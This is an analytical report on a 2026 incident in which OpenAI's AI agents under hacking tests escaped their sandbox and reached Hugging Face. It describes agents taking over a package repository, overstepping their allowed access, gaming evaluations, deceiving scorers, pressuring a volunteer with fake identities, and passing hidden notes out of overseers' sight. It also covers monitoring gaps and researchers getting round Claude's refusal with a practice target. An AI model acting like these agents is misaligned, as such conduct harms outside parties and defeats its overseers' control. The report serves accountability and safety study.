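The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the same problem, but it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, which was too late to warn anyone. All five models in the study tried to cheat on hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

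One case closely resembles the July attack. AISI had accidentally made a hacking task impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The model tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. The public did not know about the episode before July, but AISI's staff may have, since AISI gave no date for it.

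AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thought training mattered a great deal. The researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic had found that more capable models generally cheated more, but they had used tasks designed to be impossible. That may explain the difference, because a capable model has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve honestly.

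AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in which agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, days after the institute published its findings on cheating. One agent invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain their behaviour.

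AISI admitted that it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. A government institute that specialises in this work made that mistake after the Hugging Face attack, so the published research alone probably did not make the danger obvious to OpenAI beforehand. But OpenAI also had evidence from its own agents, which had been misusing the package repository since May.

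## Security flaws that outside researchers found at OpenAI

In 2026, outside researchers looked for ordinary security flaws in OpenAI's products and corporate infrastructure. The Times article describes two flaws found after the July attack, one by Hacktron and one by the Objective-See Foundation. Other researchers had reported flaws to OpenAI earlier in the year. Much of the criticism concerns how OpenAI treated the people who reported the flaws.

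### How bug bounties sort and price reports

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes the programme's scope, the rules on which of its systems outsiders may attack and how far they may go. OpenAI started its bounty in 2023 and says on its website that it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith".

Researchers can report flaws to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Reviewers first triage the reports by trying to reproduce each flaw, setting aside duplicates and anything out of scope, and rating how serious the rest are. The engineers who can fix a flaw usually see the report only after triage, so a reviewer who misjudges a report can delay it for weeks.

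Reviewers often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores each from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over the internet, needs no help from the victim, and can then read or change a lot of data. It scores lower if the attacker must already have access to the victim's computer.

The rating largely determines the payment. When the programme began, OpenAI offered $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries", according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025).

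In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme for reports of dangerous ways to misuse its AI that don't count as security flaws. A report of a way into an employee's account clearly belongs in the older programme. Reports about agents are harder to sort, because an agent that a stranger can trick into leaking files may be a security problem, a safety problem or both.

OpenAI also said it was working with the startup SpecterOps, which would continually simulate attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, SecurityWeek reported.

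### How Hacktron got in

Hacktron is a small security firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Its researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini had been studying leading AI companies for a few months when they turned to OpenAI's public help forum. In *Hacking OpenAI*, published under their online names (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), they explain that the forum interested them because people could log in to it with their OpenAI accounts, so someone who controlled the forum might be able to reach those people's accounts elsewhere.

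The forum runs on Discourse, discussion software from a company of the same name, which also hosts the forum on its own servers. On 23 July the researchers began examining how Discourse handles uploaded pictures. Discourse relied on libheif, a free software library found in many other products, to decode the picture format that iPhones use. The forum's copy of libheif had a buffer overflow flaw. A specially made picture could cause the software to write data outside the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can use to run commands on the server.

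Libheif's developers had fixed the faulty code the year before, but they had not recorded the change as a security fix. The flaw got a public entry on 19 May 2026, according to *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (Cornelißen, 2026), but in July the fix had still not reached Debian, the operating system underneath the forum's software. Debian tends to keep older versions of programs and copy security fixes into them, and the people doing the copying can easily miss a fix that isn't labelled as a security fix.

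Cornelißen scores the severity of this flaw at 7.1, while Discourse scored it at 8.8, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. The scores may differ because of where the library runs. A flaw in a picture decoder is worse on a website where strangers can upload pictures than in a program that only opens its owner's photos.

The researchers used Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, for much of the technical work. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the library lacked some security fixes, but over several sessions it could not write an exploit that worked reliably against Discourse's real set-up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July. Trent reports that the researchers gave it the same problem and it produced a working exploit in about three hours. They then adapted the exploit to the kind of server Discourse uses, and by 06:00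 UTC on 25 July they controlled the forum.

On its own, the researchers' break-in to the help forum would have been little more than embarrassing for OpenAI. The second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, made it serious. Single sign-on uses a central system to check who a person is and confirm their identity to each service. That confirmation should work only for the service the person is logging in to, so that someone who hacks the forum can't use it to log in as its visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's system gave the forum too much access. Whoever controlled the forum could get into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, and their accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without the victims having to click on anything.

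Several OpenAI employees had logged in to the forum. At least one had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub, so the researchers could reach OpenAI's monorepo. They used the employee's Codex to propose a harmless edit there, which proved they had access without requiring them to read anything secret. They stopped testing at about 15:30 UTC.

The CBS News headline *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* is a little misleading, because the researchers took over individual accounts and did not break into the model or the whole service. But rootxharsh and colleagues wrote that any member of the public who logged in to the forum, not just employees, could have lost control of an account in the same way.

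### What the speed and the cost mean

The break-in took under 72 hours, counting from the researchers' first look at picture uploads on 23 July. Over the preceding months, they had learned how OpenAI's services fit together. They had also examined Discourse before and knew that its main code was hard to attack, so they looked for a weakness in something it depended on.

The reported cost of under $3,000 also needs correcting. According to Trent, this was the cost of the AI used in Hacktron's entire campaign against products that contain libheif, including ones from Slack, Meta and GitHub. Presumably much less was spent on OpenAI. But the figure doesn't include the time of three skilled people, which would normally cost far more than the AI.

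Trent argues that people did the decisive work. The researchers chose OpenAI as the target, found the login flaw and decided to report it, while Claude wrote an exploit for a flaw in an image decoder. Claude refused to write attacks on live systems, so the researchers gave it a practice target. Trent's account seems right, but writing the exploit was a real obstacle. Opus 4.8 had failed over several sessions, and Opus 5 succeeded in an evening. A company that could once count on weeks between the announcement of such a flaw and the first working exploit may now have only hours.

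Trent also repeats Hacktron's claim that Shopify was the only company in the campaign to notice the researchers, even though they had sent thousands of faulty pictures and crashed the programs that processed them. This reflects poorly on the other companies, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI because the forum ran on Discourse's servers. OpenAI also had little time to notice anything itself, since Hacktron's report reached it within about five hours of the break-in.

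### Whether Hacktron stayed within the rules

OpenAI's bounty programme covered only part of the researchers' work, although Wright reports that they were looking for flaws as part of the programme. When OpenAI paid them, it commented that testing against the forum "was explicitly excluded from our bug bounty program". OpenAI said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", a statement The Hacker News (2026) also quotes.

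The exclusion is reasonable, because OpenAI can only give people permission to attack its own computers. Hacktron reported the picture flaw to Discourse's own bounty programme on the same day, after it had broken in. Discourse replied on the Sunday, had a fix ready on the Monday and published a warning to other forum owners on the Tuesday. Its prompt reply does not mean that it had agreed in advance to an attack on a customer's live forum.

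The researchers could have demonstrated the picture flaw on a private copy of Discourse, where they first got the exploit working. The login flaw was harder to demonstrate that way because it depended on a website that OpenAI's login system trusted. They could have described the risk to OpenAI and asked permission to test it. That would have been more correct, but it would have left the flaw open longer if OpenAI had been slow to answer.

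The order of events on 25 July raises a second doubt. The researchers sent OpenAI their first report between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC, once they were sure that the forum gave access to other products. They entered employees' accounts and proposed the edit to the monorepo after that, between 13:30 and 15:30. Bounty programmes commonly ask researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw is real. In Hacktron's defence, reviewers can dismiss a report about a help forum much more easily than one with proof of access to the company's code.

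### How OpenAI treated Hacktron

OpenAI confirmed at 22:49 UTC on a Saturday that it had fixed the login flaw, roughly 14 hours after the first report. That is fast, but the researchers had also alerted friends at OpenAI through X, so the timeline can't show how quickly the bounty programme would have worked without that help.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI at first questioned the researchers' methods. Stuckey, its security chief, wrote in a Slack channel shared with them that it was sad they had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the flaw. Pedhapati told the Times that OpenAI had seemed angry with them. Stuckey later apologised. Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesperson, thanked the researchers for sharing their findings.

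Stuckey had some reason to be annoyed, since the researchers had gone through a forum that the rules excluded and had entered employees' accounts after filing their report. But a security chief depends on strangers reporting flaws that they could sell or keep quiet about. A contemptuous message to people who have just reported a way into the company's code will probably make others less willing to report flaws.

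These details also qualify the Times's general statement, in Business Standard's copy, that OpenAI "initially disregarded" the researchers who contacted it. OpenAI fixed the flaw Hacktron found within the day, and the researchers thanked the company in their own post for its "attention to detail and fast resolution". Objecting to how someone found a flaw is different from ignoring the flaw. Hacktron has reasons to be tactful, though, because it sells security services and OpenAI has become a partner. On Hacktron's website, Pedhapati's analysis of the July attack, *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*, appears under a banner announcing that OpenAI is working with Hacktron to find flaws in its systems. The post of 13 September carried no such banner, so the partnership probably became public later.

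Pedhapati was much blunter with the Times, saying that OpenAI still had the security habits of a startup because it ran critical infrastructure on other companies' services when it could have built its own tools. He compared OpenAI's work to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and asked why the company was using Slack for it. He said the flaw could have given him full access to employees' Slack messages.

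Hacktron's findings give this criticism some support. The way in was a third-party library, in an operating system OpenAI hadn't chosen, on a forum it didn't host. Hacktron also investigated other companies' products for the same library, including Slack's. But the flaw that let the breach spread from the forum to the company was in how OpenAI had set up its own login system. A messaging service written by OpenAI would have new flaws, and fewer outsiders would be looking for them. Stricter limits on what each login can open would have helped more.

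An intruder could reach an employee's Slack messages only if the employee had connected Slack to ChatGPT or Codex, and rootxharsh and colleagues describe this access as theoretical. The Times wrote that bugs had let researchers view employees' internal communications. If it was referring to Hacktron, it was describing what the researchers could have done. The researchers say they took care not to learn anything sensitive.

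### Objective-See's stalled report

The word "disregarded" applies better to Objective-See's complaint. In September its researchers found a flaw that an attacker could use after breaking into someone's device. The attacker could have opened all of that person's private ChatGPT chats and acted in their browser session without their knowledge, 凤凰网 reports.

Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said the team had sent its findings to OpenAI's official bounty programme, where the report made no progress. It reached the right engineers only after Wardle directly contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who all responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw, paid the team $500 and acknowledged the problem, without details, in release notes published the same week as the Times article. Wardle considered $500 low for such a serious flaw and less than other companies would have paid. He said a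 company that put security first would have had a more mature process.

This is one person's account, but Wardle credited Stuckey and the other contacts, which makes it more believable. By his account, the engineers could repair the flaw and the security chief answered messages, so the delay was in triage. A researcher without friends at OpenAI would presumably have kept waiting. Pusateri's statement that OpenAI acts promptly on flaws that outsiders report matches Hacktron's timeline but conflicts with Wardle's account.

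The attack required an already compromised device, which may explain both the delay and the price. Many security teams give such flaws a low priority, reasoning that an attacker who controls someone's computer can already do a great deal of harm. That is partly right, but malicious programs often start with limited access, and well-designed software keeps them from getting more. An attacker who has got into one program shouldn't also get a person's complete ChatGPT history, which can include medical questions, work documents and private confessions.

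OpenAI had been through a similar dispute two years earlier. The developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito discovered that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text. The app did not use the Mac's sandbox protections, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024), and Vieito wrote a small program to show how easily other software could read the chats. Moonlock's *ChatGPT for macOS allowed any malware to access your chats* says he went public because he disagreed with OpenAI's assessment of his report. OpenAI seems to have based that assessment on the attacker needing access to the victim's device. After Vieito went public, OpenAI updated the app. In both disputes, the person who found the flaw had to go around the official channel to get it fixed, but two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

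### Flaws that researchers reported before the attack

Outside researchers had been reporting flaws to OpenAI before its agents escaped on 8 July. Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, found a flaw it named AgentForger in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which act on behalf of an organisation's staff. The Hacker News reported on 24 July that an attacker who got somebody to click on a single phishing link could have created an agent inside that person's organisation, authorised it and set it running unnoticed. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June.

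The disclosure process for AgentForger worked as it should, at least in outline. Zenity reported the flaw privately, OpenAI fixed it, and the public learned of it more than six weeks later. Hacktron also waited seven weeks after OpenAI's fix before publishing its post. The complaints in the Times come from Hacktron and Objective-See, not Zenity, perhaps because AgentForger was easier to handle. The flaw was in a product that OpenAI sells, so finding it didn't require going through another company's server. Exploiting it took only a click from the victim, whereas Objective-See's flaw required a compromised device. But the repair date can't show that OpenAI acted quickly without the date of the report, and the absence of a public dispute is weak evidence that everything went smoothly.

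A case from March 2026 is more like Hacktron's. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a flaw in Codex that could expose login credentials. An attacker with access to a shared code project could have used it to compromise several people working on that project. OpenAI fixed the flaw and limited what the credentials gave access to and how long they lasted. The researchers cautioned that coding agents have "access to sensitive credentials and organizational resources". Four months later, Hacktron used an employee's Codex account to reach OpenAI's own code. The March fix addressed one way of stealing credentials, but the broader danger was that a single account could give access to so much else.

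Hacktron wasn't a stranger to OpenAI's products by July either. By early February, Hacktron had published a critical flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

### What a slow reply or a small payment can show

A slow reply leaves users exposed for longer, because an attacker may find the same flaw while the report waits. It is also direct evidence of how a company triages reports, but much weaker evidence of how well it builds its systems or how fast it repairs them. Wardle's report, for example, stalled and then moved quickly once the right people had seen it. A company can also answer every report within an hour and still have insecure systems, such as a login system that trusts a help forum.

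Payments are even harder to interpret. Objective-See's $500 reward is 0.5% of the current maximum and $300 above the lowest reward OpenAI offered in 2023, so reviewers evidently thought the flaw was minor, though they may have been wrong. OpenAI still fixed it, so a low rating does not mean that the company left a flaw open.

Hacktron's $6,500 was thirteen times as much, but still a small sum for a way into employees' accounts and the company's main code store. OpenAI says it was paying only for the flaw on its own side. That explains why the award left out the forum, but it doesn't really explain the amount, since the login flaw was the one that led to the code. Trent quotes a commentator, Theo Jaffee, who guessed that a thief would have paid a thousand times as much, or even $100 million. Trent doesn't vouch for those numbers but thinks the gap between the bounty and the value of the code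 is the real problem.

A bounty can't match what a thief would pay, but it doesn't have to, because selling stolen access is a crime that most bounty researchers would never consider. But researchers choose which companies to study, and low payments give them a reason to study others. Security firms like Hacktron also gain publicity and customers from a famous target, so they may accept a small payment that would put off someone working alone. Wardle's comparison with what other companies pay is therefore more useful than Jaffee's comparison with the black market, though Wardle gave only a general expectation and no price list.

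The Times's examples also can't show how OpenAI usually behaves, because researchers with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter than those who got a polite reply and a fair payment. The number of flaws isn't a good measure either, because a famous company that pays for reports will receive more of them than an obscure one that doesn't. It would be more useful to know how long OpenAI typically takes to fix serious flaws and how many are waiting at any time. Employees told the Times that hackers were still sending the company warnings about flaws it had not yet fixed, and that more such problems would probably come to light. This suggests a backlog, but 凤凰网's account of their remarks gives no figures, and any large company will have some reports waiting.

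## Alerts OpenAI received before the attack

While outside researchers were finding security flaws in OpenAI's accounts and apps, the company's own agents were finding them in its test environment. The agents had been misusing the package repository since April 2026, and OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools detected something wrong at least three times before the escape on 8 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account. Two employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave a shorter one on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

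The table's dates come from OpenAI's technical report and are in UTC. "No sign" means that OpenAI does not describe anyone noticing the event when it happened.

| Date | Event | Noticed at the time? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first unexpected file to the package repository | No sign | None |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there for other agents | No sign | None |
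| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository | Yes, by an internal team at around this time | None described |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the repository | No sign | None |
| 27 June | Agents scan the internal network | Yes, by a monitoring tool | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | The repository crashes | Yes | Staff restore the service and investigate |
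| 5 July | Responders find the takeover | Yes | OpenAI takes the repository offline |
| 6 July | A rebuilt repository goes into service | | OpenAI reports the flaw to the software's maker |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No sign | None until 19 July |

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but does not specify which findings they checked. The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues reveals little about the months before July because nearly all the agent transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later.

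### April and May: notes between agents

OpenAI reports that an agent wrote the first file at 07:59 on 20 April, but not what the file contained or why the agent wrote it. The shared login that OpenAI had given agents for downloading software also let them save files, so they could build the message board without breaking into anything. A tool that looks for break-ins therefore had little to detect.

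The first note came from an agent whose training task needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. The agent reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a request in the repository. At Black Hat, Wallace said staff had "accidentally forgot to upload the file" for one of the tasks, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). By 13 May other agents had found the notes and were adding their own.

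That same day, eight weeks before the escape, an agent looking for the missing file searched Hugging Face's website using a user's login that was already exposed on the internet. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated task found six more exposed logins and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small application there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the July attack. It does not describe anyone noticing that its agents had used these logins.

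In late May, about six weeks before the escape, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. This is the earliest sighting that OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI does not say which team it was, how the team made the discovery or whether the team told anyone.

Whatever the team did, the route stayed open. On 4 June, agents were sending requests to an outside address through the repository. On 11 June, OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model that could read what earlier models had left in the repository, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the repository.

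The missed sighting had worse consequences because the research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the message board and the way onto the internet were both open. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some models for improvising ways to communicate, and that this probably made the repository a more obvious place to leave messages during tests. Deleting the messages later would not undo what the model had learned.

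### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a flaw in how the repository handled logins to gain administrator rights. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a scan that tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. Intruders often use these scans to find their next target.

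The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the repository to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The responders had found agents talking to each other in a test where each was supposed to work alone, so the isolation had already failed, however harmless the network scan looked. A possible defence is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a scan from that test would look less alarming than one from an employee's laptop. The responders may also have believed that the agents were still safely inside the company's network.

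The responders also seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, since OpenAI dates the discovery of the takeover to 5 July. It is unclear whether they knew about the late May sighting. The word "advised" also leaves unclear who decided to let the run continue.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI missed the takeover on 26 June. It failed to act on 27 June, when its monitoring raised an alert and staff looked into it but left the test running.

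### The outage and the repairs

For the next week, agents ran their own commands on the repository and shared logins and results on the message board. Their heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders restoring the service found an unauthorised account, unauthorised file stores and add-ons that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50.

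By then the agents had controlled the repository for almost nine days. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), a report on the Black Hat talk, the outage prompted the investigation. OpenAI therefore found out largely because the agents had overloaded a server, and they might have kept control for longer if they hadn't.

Once OpenAI knew, it moved fast. It took the repository offline, saved its contents for investigators and cancelled the agents' logins. A rebuilt repository was running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident was opened. OpenAI removed the shared login from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. (The timeline in OpenAI's summary lists the rebuild under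 8 July, which makes it look as if the repair and the escape happened on the same day.)

The rebuild also wiped the message board. Axios' account of the Black Hat talk lists this as one of the repairs, while OpenAI's later summary calls it a "side effect". The later version is easier to believe, because OpenAI also admits that the leaders in charge of the response didn't know the board existed. The difference matters because people who delete a board to stop agents from talking will probably watch for a new one, while people rebuilding a hacked server have no particular reason to.

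The repairs dealt with a flaw in JFrog's product but left in place a repository that many sandboxes shared and that could still reach the internet. The repairs seemed to work at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. At 12:06 a.m. on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

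OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios. The technical report does not say who approved the restart or what they checked first. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that its systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that in each case "evaluations were allowed to continue". This is accurate for 27 June but slightly unfair for 5 July. OpenAI writes that its hacking tests "resumed" on 7 July, so it must have interrupted them. But the interruption lasted two days at most, and OpenAI describes no wider inquiry into what the agents had been doing.

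### What OpenAI was monitoring

Chain-of-thought monitoring can sometimes reveal what an agent is trying to achieve, which a network tool that detects scans or odd logins can't do. An automatic system checks the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, for signs of misconduct. Such a system would have had plenty of evidence in this case, because OpenAI found that the models were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

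OpenAI already had such monitoring but had not used it on these tests. According to its technical report, the effort had focused on agents doing internal coding, not on research workloads such as training and evaluations. OpenAI's summary from the same day describes slightly broader coverage, saying the monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and a large majority of its internal coding, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

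The two descriptions leave open whether the monitors covered the training runs in which the message board began. If they did, they missed the notes or nobody acted on what they found. If they didn't, a model that OpenAI was training for persistence learned to look for loopholes with nobody checking its reasoning. OpenAI has since reviewed one of the runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. It used monitors that it had improved with hindsight, so the result can't show what the older ones would have caught.

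Monitoring coding agents first made some sense, since they work on the company's real code and the test agents were supposed to be confined to a sandbox. But as a result, OpenAI watched an agent fixing a bug for one of its engineers more closely than an agent practising break-ins with its usual safeguards off. METR's praise for OpenAI's monitoring in June applied to the agents that staff used, not the ones under test.

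*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that the monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had been harsher after the Black Hat talk. He said companies like OpenAI could study the logs of what their agents do, which "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). Delangue is hardly neutral, since his company was attacked. There were too many logs for people to read, which is a reason to run automatic monitors, and OpenAI had monitors it could have switched on. According to SC Media, OpenAI was using AI to get through more than 7 billion logs.

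### Why the alerts did not reach the right people

The internal team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, and the responders who investigated the port sweep had seen it by 27 June. But OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' messages was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders were dealing with the same repository and test that their on-call staff had looked into eight days earlier.

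OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether the responders did not pass on what they had found, or did and the leaders didn't see why it mattered. OpenAI says it is still reviewing what went wrong. Timing may have played some part, since 27 June was a Saturday and the outage came on a holiday weekend, but OpenAI has not mentioned staffing.

OpenAI's own explanation has more to do with how it classified problems. It wrote that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A port sweep goes to the security team, for example, but an agent asking other agents for a missing file looks more like a research result. Early in September OpenAI gave a similar explanation for another episode, writing that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", SiliconANGLE reported. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's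 intentions. Unlike a security incident, a research question does not require someone to decide that day whether to shut something down.

OpenAI published two versions of its main admission on 26 August. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote "should have" and listed weak escalation among the causes of the attack. OpenAI thus conceded in the summary that staff ought to have acted on the information, as critics had been saying, and not only that the information was there. It did not specify in either version which signals it meant.

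### How the account changed after Black Hat

OpenAI's account at Black Hat was more favorable to its staff. The talk began with a training run on 7 May, then covered the agents' notes, their first internet access and the outage of 4 July. Willison's timeline, based on the video, omits both the internal team's sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the models had exchanged information for months "unbeknownst to OpenAI employees". The phrase may have been the reporter's rather than the speakers'. However, three weeks later OpenAI acknowledged that employees had come across the message board twice.

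According to the August report, OpenAI saw some warning signs before July but failed to act on them. This is more embarrassing for the company than the early coverage, which gave the impression that OpenAI had seen nothing. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* (2026), for instance, described agents compromising the company's infrastructure for weeks without anyone detecting them.

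There are innocent explanations for the difference. The talk was short and arranged at the last minute, and OpenAI was still investigating. It may not yet have traced the first file back to 20 April, since the talk did not begin there. A remark by one team in May could easily take weeks to find. These explanations fit the 27 June alert less well, because OpenAI's own responders had handled it and linked it to ExploitGym. However, OpenAI eventually published the alert, along with the advice not to stop the test.

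### The German wiki

The technical report also leaves out an episode that may have alerted someone at OpenAI before 27 June. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* described research into DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which used the site to swap advice on cheating at their tasks and getting around restrictions. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI.

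The agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to Willison. On 21 June, the site began receiving visits from addresses on OpenAI's network that resembled a person browsing. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. The timing is circumstantial evidence for this. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement did not say what the company had known or when it had found out. On 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using other websites to coordinate.

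If the inference is right, somebody at OpenAI stopped a group of agents for using an unauthorised message board five days before on-call staff let another group continue. The people who made the two decisions could have been unaware of each other's case. That would fit OpenAI's admission about weak escalation, as well as two people's statements to Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki only "weeks ago", well after June.

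OpenAI says the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. This is reasonable for a report about how the attack happened but less convincing for a list of early signs, since the technical report includes other episodes that OpenAI considers unconnected, such as the agents' use of exposed Hugging Face logins on 26 May. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

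### How far the record supports the employees

Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. OpenAI has admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations in question. This is the best support for what the employees said because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on hindsight about a single alert.

The nine days of undetected administrator control also support the employees' warnings. The alert of 27 June supports them only in part, because a monitoring tool raised it promptly and people then misjudged it. More monitoring would have produced more alerts for the same on-call staff, who had already seen one and advised carrying on. If the employees asked only for better tools in their emails, they did not address how staff judged the alerts.

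The record also mixes tests with training. The May notes came from training runs, which may not be what the employees meant. OpenAI's report describes the agent that left the first note as in a training run, but the list of events at the back describes the file as missing from an "evaluation". The first clear record of the kind of evaluation the emails seem to describe is from 26 June.

The technical report includes little about the employees' other worry, that weak monitoring would give OpenAI a false picture of what its models could do. Agents that share answers can score higher than they would alone, so the message board could have distorted results in May and June. OpenAI does not say whether it rechecked the scores from those months.

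Neither the report nor the talk shows who received or read the emails. OpenAI refers to "leaders responsible for incident detection and response", who may not be the executives the employees wrote to. It doesn't say whether any top executive had heard about the late May sighting, the 27 June alert or the takeover before the tests resumed. It also doesn't connect the restart to a launch date, the reason executives gave the employees for testing quickly. The two-day turnaround looks hurried, but it may have reflected confidence in the repair.

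Casar also asked OpenAI about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which, if true, would bear much more directly on the emails. Casar wrote that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied them in any document. Disconnecting a running monitor usually takes a decision, and someone at OpenAI would know who made it, whereas a monitor can be left off a new kind of test by oversight.

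## Whether acting on the warnings would have prevented the attack

A warning could have helped prevent the attack only if it came in time, concerned something the agents used, and suggested a remedy that would have stopped them.

Several things had to go wrong together for the attack to happen. Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Their sandboxes shared a package repository that could reach the internet, and its software had flaws. Nobody stopped the agents in the three days between their escape and the first break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI dates to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face's servers also had flaws, and some of its users had left their logins exposed. OpenAI could not control the weaknesses at Hugging Face, but it could have addressed the other problems.

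In the table, the "obvious remedy" is what a sensible person might have done on receiving the warning, without knowing what came later. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can rerun the events of July to check it.

| Warning | Before the attack? | About a system involved in it? | Obvious remedy | Would it have broken the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two employees' emails | Yes | Yes, monitoring of models under test | Run the existing reasoning monitors on tests | Probably, if staff acted on the alerts |
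| Internal team's sighting, late May | Yes | Yes, the repository | Close the message board and the route to the internet | Possibly |
| Alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes, the repository | Stop the run and inspect the repository | Doubtful |
| Takeover found on 5 July | Yes | Yes, the repository | Repair the flaw, as OpenAI did | No |
| ExploitGym paper, May | Yes | Yes, the test itself | Drop tasks that no model had solved | Possibly |
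| METR's report on four companies, May | Yes | Only in general | Monitor agents more widely | Possibly |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | Yes | Yes, the model with the smaller part | Isolate Sol more strictly | Doubtful |
| Staff worries about theft | Yes | No | Restrict access to code and documents | No |
| Codex and ChatGPT flaws fixed by June | Yes | No | Fix them | No |
| Hacktron's report | No | No | Fix the forum and login flaws | No |
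| Objective-See's report | No | No | Fix the chat flaw | No |

Stopping the run flagged on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the attack, although that alert looks like the clearest missed chance. The attack came from new runs that OpenAI launched after rebuilding the repository. If responders had looked harder in June, they would probably have found the takeover a week earlier and made the same repair. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this repair failed within two days.

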